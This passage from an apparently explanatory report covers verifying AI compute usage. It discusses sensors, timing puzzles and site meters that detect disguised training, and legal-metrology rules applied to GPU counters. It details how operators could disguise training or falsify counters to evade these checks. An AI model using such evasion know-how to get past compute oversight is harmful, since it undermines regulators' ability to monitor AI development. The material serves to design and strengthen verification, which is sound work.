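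Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise against software that had learned from the other three. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the hardest one only 48–88% of the time. An extra rule based on the power dips raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. The probe doesn't respond to steady current, so it could not also measure energy for the consistency check.

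*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests software that learns what permitted work looks like on a particular chip and flags anything different, so it needs no examples of disguised training. In a day of recordings from one H200, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time.

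The method depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. If the operator trained a model during those recordings, the software could later miss hidden training without raising any false alarms. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and test the software with known training runs. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not have been training.

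A meter for a whole site might also reveal training, because a large training run alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the site's power draw rise and fall. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this pattern and wrote software that tracks its rhythm as it drifts. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

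The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the detection software still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small-scale experiments, this disguise required 93–267% more compute to train a model equally well. Other loads with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms, and nobody has yet tested the software on a real data centre.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 97.6% accurate on undisguised workloads absent from its training data, but 43–87% accurate on the hardest disguised workloads. It depends on NVML readings, so it would be an independent check only on chips that met Rahman and Tajdari's three hardware conditions.

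### Timing and memory tests

Monfared and colleagues designed tests that need no sensors, for cases where the operator may have modified both the host computer and the GPU. An outside party sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer.

| Test | What the GPU has to do | What a slow answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try many inputs to a memory-hungry function until one gives a valid output | Other work is using the GPU's cores or memory |
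| Delay puzzle | Carry out long chains of calculations, each step needing the last | Other work is using the ordinary cores |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices until one result is valid | Other work is using the tensor cores |
| Memory test | Process data that should be stored in the GPU's own memory | The data is no longer there |

The matrix puzzle comes closest to checking tensor activity. Its matrices were 32,768 by 32,768, so each multiplication takes about 7.0 × 10¹³ FLOP, which an H100 needs at least 0.07 seconds to perform at its peak 16-bit speed. The outside party can check the result with a quick random test instead of repeating the multiplication. On an H100, the answers took longer when a language model was running at the same time, and larger models caused longer delays. Slow answers from a chip whose record showed idle tensor cores would be suspicious.

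Small differences would be hard to detect because the time to find a valid result varies randomly. The times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of 100 answers has a random error of about 10%, and reducing that to 5% takes 400 answers. Running puzzles constantly also uses power and slows the chip's legitimate work.

The memory test runs only occasionally and barely slows other work. The GPU stores 60 gigabytes of random data, and the outside party asks about it at unpredictable times up to two minutes apart. On an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory. A language model with 72 billion parameters did not fit in the remaining space and pushed some of the data out, which caused a visible delay. A smaller model that fit there would go undetected, however much arithmetic it did. Reserving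 60 of a chip's 80 gigabytes would also heavily burden an honest developer.

Monfared and colleagues did not set a passing threshold for any of the tests or measure how often the results would be wrong. The tests could therefore prompt an inspection but are not yet enough to justify a penalty.

### How large a falsehood each check could expose

| Check | Falsehood it could expose | What it would miss |
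|---|---|---|
| Energy meter on one chip | A total understated by more than roughly 60%, if data movement can't explain the extra energy | Most smaller understatements |
| Power-based estimate calibrated on similar work | Probably one of 40% or more | Understatements close to its error of 10–25% |
| Site power meter | Missing chips that add about 30% to the expected power | Chips at other sites or with their own power supply |
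| Current probe on a chip | Training recorded as inference or idle time | Any false total for declared training |
| Site meter that looks for a training rhythm | A large undeclared training run, in simulation | Training without a regular rhythm |
| Timing and memory tests | Heavy use of a chip recorded as idle | Small differences in activity, and small models in the memory test |

In the earlier example, the record showed an OFU of 26% when the true figure was 34%, so it hid about 8% of the chips' capacity. According to Kimpson and colleagues, an energy meter combined with a rerun of the declared work could miss hidden work using up to 34% of capacity, so it might not catch this false reading. The limit falls below 8% only if the verifier also assumes that the hidden work used as much energy as a real transformer. These limits come from A100s, so they apply only roughly to H100s.

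## How do regulators approve meters that run on software?

Electricity meters, fuel pumps and shop scales run on software that someone could profit from altering. Legal metrology, the body of law on measurements in trade and public enforcement, has long dealt with this problem. Regulators examine a design before it goes on sale, require a test and a seal for each instrument, and check instruments in use. Today's GPU counters would fail most of the security rules for such instruments. Accuracy is a smaller obstacle, as long as the inspector knows the number format.

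### From a design to an instrument in use

The first step is type approval, in which an authority examines one or more specimens of a design. OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (D 31, 2023) is guidance from the intergovernmental body for legal metrology. It requires the manufacturer to submit a list of the software that affects the result, every command the instrument accepts, and the settings that need protection. Examiners compare the instrument with reference measurements and try to change protected settings. If the risk of fraud is high, they can also read the source code. The certificate lists the approved software versions and explains how to display the version on an instrument and how to check its seals.

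The second step is verification, which checks that an individual instrument matches the approved design and measures correctly. An instrument that passes gets a mark or certificate. Any later interference is made visible by its seals, which can be physical seals on the case or a software counter that goes up each time someone changes a setting. In one of OIML's examples, the manufacturer marks the counter's starting value on the instrument. If the displayed value no longer matches, the law treats this as a broken physical seal.

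National law sets how often an instrument must be re-verified. Each time, an inspector checks that the software version is listed on the certificate, that the seals are intact and that the settings are within their allowed range. Market surveillance authorities also check products on sale and can have faulty ones withdrawn.

The United States has a similar system, but state and local governments do most of the enforcement. Many states adopt Handbook 44, a model code of specifications and tolerances published by NIST, the federal standards institute. The National Type Evaluation Program (NTEP) tests designs and issues certificates, and local inspectors test individual devices. Handbook 44 requires more evidence when settings are easier to change remotely. A physical seal can be enough if someone has to open the device to change its settings, but a device that can be reconfigured over a network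 needs an event log. GPU counters would need a log too. In *OIML*, a NIST newsletter article, Delak (2020) wrote that guidelines for approval and inspection had typically not accounted for the growing role of software.

### The European rules on software

The EU's Measuring Instruments Directive of 2014 covers ten kinds of instrument, including electricity meters, fuel dispensers and taximeters. A companion directive covers shop scales. Neither covers GPU counters, so the EU would need new legislation to extend these rules to them.

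The Measuring Instruments Directive requires that an instrument have no feature likely to make fraud easier and that connecting another device not distort its results. Software critical to the measurement must be identifiable and secure, and any interference must leave evidence. The manufacturer must protect stored and transmitted data against accidental and deliberate corruption.

WELMEC, a cooperation between European legal metrology authorities, publishes advisory guides on how to meet these rules. The main one, WELMEC's *Software Guide* (2026), also known as Guide 7.2, replaced the 2025 edition with a new approach based on risk. Manufacturers have 18 months in which they can still use the old edition if the new one causes problems. The new guide has three core requirements:

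1. The instrument must protect its software, settings, measurement data, results, evidence of interference and inscriptions.
2. If the protection works by revealing changes, the instrument must keep clear evidence and check itself periodically. After a forbidden change, it must stop displaying readings, and it must also either mark its results as invalid or provide evidence that they are invalid.
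3. If a change doesn't require a new verification, the instrument must record when it happened and what changed.

The guide also lists 13 kinds of attack or accident that examiners must consider. One is misuse of the operating system's administrator account, and another is interference with data in transit, such as replaying old data. Both are ways to falsify GPU readings. To test for administrator misuse, an examiner logs in as administrator, changes settings and checks that each change leaves evidence.

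OIML's text explains what the protections involve in practice.

Software that affects a meter's result needs a unique identifier, which an inspector can display or print. Any modification requires a new identifier. At the higher risk level, the software can calculate a checksum of its own code, so a modified program would normally show a different value.

An instrument can also run software unrelated to the measurement, but that software may communicate with the measuring software only through a protected interface that rejects undocumented commands. The measuring software has priority when both need the processor. If the manufacturer can't separate the two, all of the software falls under legal control.

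A meter must either prevent changes to protected settings, such as calibration factors, or leave evidence of them. In one of OIML's examples, the administrator's password is on a label inside the sealed case, so nobody can read it without breaking the seal. The operator of a GPU cluster needs the administrator's password for everyday work, so it couldn't be sealed away like this.

The event log records the time of each event and, when a setting changes, its old and new values. It must be impossible to delete or improperly alter, and it must survive software updates.

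After a "verified" software update, the instrument must be verified again before it is used for legal purposes. A "traced" update does not require this, but the instrument must check that the new software is intact and comes from the certificate's owner, and it must record every update attempt. If either check fails, the instrument keeps the old version or stops measuring. A traced update must not change existing settings, and all new versions need approval.

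### Risk classes

The depth of an examination depends on the instrument's risk class, which WELMEC's *Risk-Based Approach to Software Examination* (2026) defines by three levels:

| Class | Protection against deliberate changes | Examination of software | Match with the approved software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Low | Low |
| B | Middle | Middle | Low |
| C | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| D | High | Middle | Middle |
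| E | High | High | Middle |
| F | High | High | High |

Middle protection means that the software resists changes made with simple tools such as text editors, and high protection means that it also resists debuggers and software development tools. A high level of examination usually includes the source code. A middle level of matching requires the measuring software in every instrument to be identical to the approved version, and a high level requires all the software to be identical.

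Electricity meters are in class C, the default. Class C would be too low for a GPU meter, because AI developers employ people who write GPU software. Class E would be more suitable. Class F would be impractical, because it would freeze all the software on the machine, including the programs that train the model.

### How accurate an electricity meter has to be

The Measuring Instruments Directive sets a maximum permissible error for each kind of instrument. Electricity meters have three accuracy classes, which are separate from the risk classes. These are the limits for a single-phase meter, the usual type in homes, at ordinary load currents:

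| Operating temperature | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 30 °C | 3.5% | 2% | 0.7% |
| −10 to 5 °C, or 30 to 40 °C | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| −25 to −10 °C, or 40 to 55 °C | 7% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| −40 to −25 °C, or 55 to 70 °C | 9% | 4% | 1.5% |

A meter must not exploit these limits or systematically favour one side. A manufacturer therefore can't design a class B meter to always read 1.9% too high, even though that error is within the limit.

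Gas billing has a problem similar to the GPU's missing number format. A gas meter measures volume, but the customer may pay for energy, which depends on the composition of the gas. While working on a recent amendment to the Measuring Instruments Directive, the Council of the European Union discussed an error limit of 0.05% for the energy calculation alone. A compute law could set one limit for the tensor activity reading and a much stricter one for the arithmetic that converts it to FLOP. The number format would need separate evidence, as the composition of the gas does.

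### How GPU counters compare with the rules

This table applies the main rules to a data-centre GPU that its operator meters with NVIDIA's ordinary software.

| Rule | GPU counters today | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The software identifies itself | Driver, firmware and DCGM have version numbers, but a modified driver can report the old number | Partly met |
| Other software can't interfere | Developer tools can compete with DCGM for the counters, and the driver that carries the readings also runs all other work | Not met |
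| Changed settings leave evidence | An administrator can change what the counters record without leaving protected evidence | Not met |
| Nobody can delete the event log | The operator controls the disk that holds the logs | Not met |
| Updates are authentic, approved and recorded | The chip rejects firmware without NVIDIA's signature, but no authority approves versions and the operator can replace the driver | Partly met |
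| Nobody can reset the total unnoticed | Users can reset the counters, which have no protected lifetime total | Not met |
| Data is protected in transit and storage | Readings are unsigned when they pass through the driver and reach the disk | Not met |
| Examiners can inspect the software | NVIDIA publishes the source code of the driver's kernel part, but not of the firmware or NVPerf | Partly met |
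| An inspector can test the reading against a reference | A matrix multiplication with known dimensions has a known number of operations | Met |
| The instrument can prove its integrity remotely | Attestation covers the chip and its firmware, but not the driver or the readings | Partly met |

A GPU meter could satisfy more of these rules without a seal on the whole server. OIML accepts that nobody can fully secure a general-purpose device such as a smartphone, and suggests digitally signing the data instead. In one example, a sealed instrument signs its result and sends it to a phone, and anyone who doubts the displayed number can check the signature. Similarly, a GPU's firmware could calculate the total, sign it and send it to the host computer. The firmware would also have to reserve the counters for the meter and record every change to their settings.

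Signatures alone would not reveal missing records, so the records in OIML's cloud storage example are also numbered consecutively. If an inspector received records 501 and 503 but not 502, the gap would be obvious. When the instrument can't reach the cloud, it stores records locally, and it stops measuring when that storage is full.

For a GPU, a rule like this could mean that the chip accepts no new work until its meter is running again. OIML distinguishes measurements that can be stopped, such as a fuel pump's, from those that can't, such as a heat meter's. A GPU is closer to the fuel pump because it can stop between kernels. However, one faulty meter could halt a training run on thousands of chips.

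WELMEC also requires an electricity meter's display to have enough digits to run for 4,000 hours at full load without returning to its starting value. At its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 would perform about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP in that time. A 64-bit register that counted single operations would overflow after a little over five hours. Counting in units of a billion FLOP would solve this.

### An error budget

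An error budget lists each source of error and adds up their effects. This one is for the H100 and assumes that the regulator wants the number of operations the model's formula requires, as under the European Commission's guidelines.

Padding always makes the counter reading too high, so a meter that didn't correct for it would consistently disadvantage the developer. In the controlled tests, padding averaged 2–5% for large matrices and reached a maximum of about 12%. If the inspector divided every reading by 1.04 to remove typical padding, the corrected total for a job with 12% padding would still be about 7% too high.

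Reading the clock every 30 seconds adds at most 0.4% error, and less over a month. The number format adds no error if the inspector knows it. If the work could have been anything from all 16-bit to all 8-bit, the true total is between one and two times the 16-bit figure. Reporting the midpoint, 1.5 times the 16-bit figure, would limit the error to a third of the reported total.

| Source of error | Format known | Format unknown (8-bit or 16-bit) |
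|---|---|---|
| Padding, after the correction | up to 7.1% | up to 7.1% |
| Clock readings | up to 0.4% | up to 0.4% |
| Number format | none | up to 33% |
| All together, worst case | about 7.5% | about 39% |

If the format is known, the worst-case error is almost four times the 2% limit for a class B electricity meter at room temperature, but only a quarter of the Commission's 30% margin. The worst-case error exceeds both if the format is unknown. On Blackwell chips, which also support 4-bit training, the format alone could cause a 60% error.

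Rough job records, if genuine, would tell the inspector enough about number formats to estimate the total within the Commission's 30% margin. If a chip spends half of its tensor time on 8-bit work, the inspector could misjudge that share by 25 percentage points and still be within the margin, even with the other errors. Reducing the format error alone to 2% would require knowing the share to within 3 points.

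The budget leaves out recomputation. If a developer used full recomputation and the inspector didn't know, the worst-case error with a known format would rise from 7.5% to just over 30%.

A law based on the operations the chip executed would avoid the errors from padding and recomputation. In the controlled tests, the average error on an H100 after the padding correction was less than 0.1 percentage points of peak speed for 16-bit and 8-bit work, or about 0.4% of the total for a chip running at a quarter of its peak. Adding the clock error brings this to less than 1%, which would be good enough for class B. However, a maximum permissible error applies to every reading, not the average. The tests showed only that every corrected 16-bit and 8-bit result was within 2 points, so a single reading on the same chip could be off by 8%. A laboratory would need to publish the largest errors before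 anyone could give an H100 an accuracy class.

### Objections to approving GPUs as meters

One objection is that chips change too quickly for type approval. NVIDIA launched the H100 in 2022, and Rubin is already the second generation after it. Legal metrology changes much more slowly. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/706* amended the Measuring Instruments Directive in March 2026 to cover electric vehicle chargers, among other things. According to ESG Post's *EU updates measuring instruments rules to accelerate EV charging and hydrogen rollout*, member states have 24 months to write the changes into national law, and the transitional period for chargers is 48 months, so the rules for chargers will not apply in full until 2030.

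Most of that delay comes from writing the law, and a regulator would do that only once if the law were general enough. WELMEC wrote its core requirements so that new technology would not force a rewrite. Testing a chip is much faster. Repeating Pedersen and colleagues' controlled test would take about 42 hours per number format on one chip, so a laboratory could test four formats in a week. OIML also allows components to be evaluated separately, so NVIDIA could reuse an approved metering circuit in its next chip. The laboratory should still repeat the accuracy tests, because Intel's floating-point counters were wrong, then absent, then repaired within a few generations.

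NVIDIA's closed software is a more serious difficulty. An examiner would need the source code of the firmware and of NVPerf, the library that turns raw counts into metrics, though NVIDIA would not have to publish it. OIML requires manufacturers to give their source code to the authority when the risk level calls for it, and to attest that the instrument has no hidden functions. An examiner could already use a decoder like Wang and colleagues' to check NVPerf's arithmetic without the source code, but could not check the firmware this way.

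Meter manufacturers cooperate with regulators because they can't legally sell an unapproved meter for billing. NVIDIA sells its chips for computing, so it has no such incentive to open its firmware to examiners. A government would have to create that incentive, for example by requiring approved meters on chips used for very large training runs.

A third objection is that there is no reference standard for a FLOP. Examiners check an electricity meter against a more accurate one, whose accuracy they can trace to a national standard. But OIML's definition of measurement includes counting, and the formula for the number of operations in a matrix multiplication gives an exact reference count.

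A regulator could build the reference into the chip. OIML describes scales that weigh a built-in weight when a remote inspector asks them to. A GPU could likewise store an approved matrix program and run it on request. An operator might stop falsifying readings during a test, so the test program would have to look like ordinary work and run at unpredictable times.

Agreement on what to count is missing. A standards body would have to decide whether to count padding and recomputation, how to treat integer operations, and whether an addition and a multiplication done in one step are one operation or two. These are choices of convention, so better hardware can't settle them.

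Electricity metering also has a safeguard that compute metering lacks, because two parties have opposing interests in the reading. The household wants a low reading and the supplier wants a high one, so an error in either direction is likely to bother one of them. The Measuring Instruments Directive helps the household by requiring a display that it can read without tools. A developer that trains on its own chips has no customer or supplier to check the number, so inspectors would have to check it, probably more often than they check household meters.

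### A public observatory for GPU telemetry

A proposal published in September 2026 would set up an "Open Compute Verification Observatory", starting with the readings that GPUs in public clusters already provide. The clusters would publish these readings, labelled with what the chips were doing, so that researchers could develop and compare methods on real workloads. Network monitoring, external sensors and attestation would come later. The proposal's author, a researcher who works on GPU auditing tools, hopes the observatory could grow into an international measurement body similar to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures.

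The model for this is Galmon, a volunteer project that monitors Galileo, the European satellite navigation system. In July 2019, Galileo failed for about a week, and official channels gave almost no information. Within roughly two months, the software developer Bert Hubert and other volunteers had built a network of receivers that tracked the satellites independently. They could do this because the satellites broadcast their signals to everyone and the EU had published the format.

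GPU telemetry currently has neither advantage, because it stays inside the operator's data centre unless the operator sends it out, and NVIDIA doesn't fully document the counters. The volunteers also didn't have to worry that Galileo's operators were faking the signal.

The proposal suggests starting in Switzerland, where the Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips. The Swiss AI Initiative used Alps to train Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data are public. The proposal mainly aims to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work, but such a site would suit FLOP metering even better. If Alps also published tensor activity and number formats, anyone could calculate how many operations a training step of Apertus requires and compare the result with the counters. This would be the first such test on large training runs outside NVIDIA. It would also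 show how much padding and recomputation real jobs contain, which inspectors currently have to guess.

The observatory would do little to catch a dishonest developer because participation would be voluntary. The author concedes that it would mainly attract operators nobody is worried about. AI companies might also take part to appear cooperative, and then argue that mandatory checks are unnecessary.
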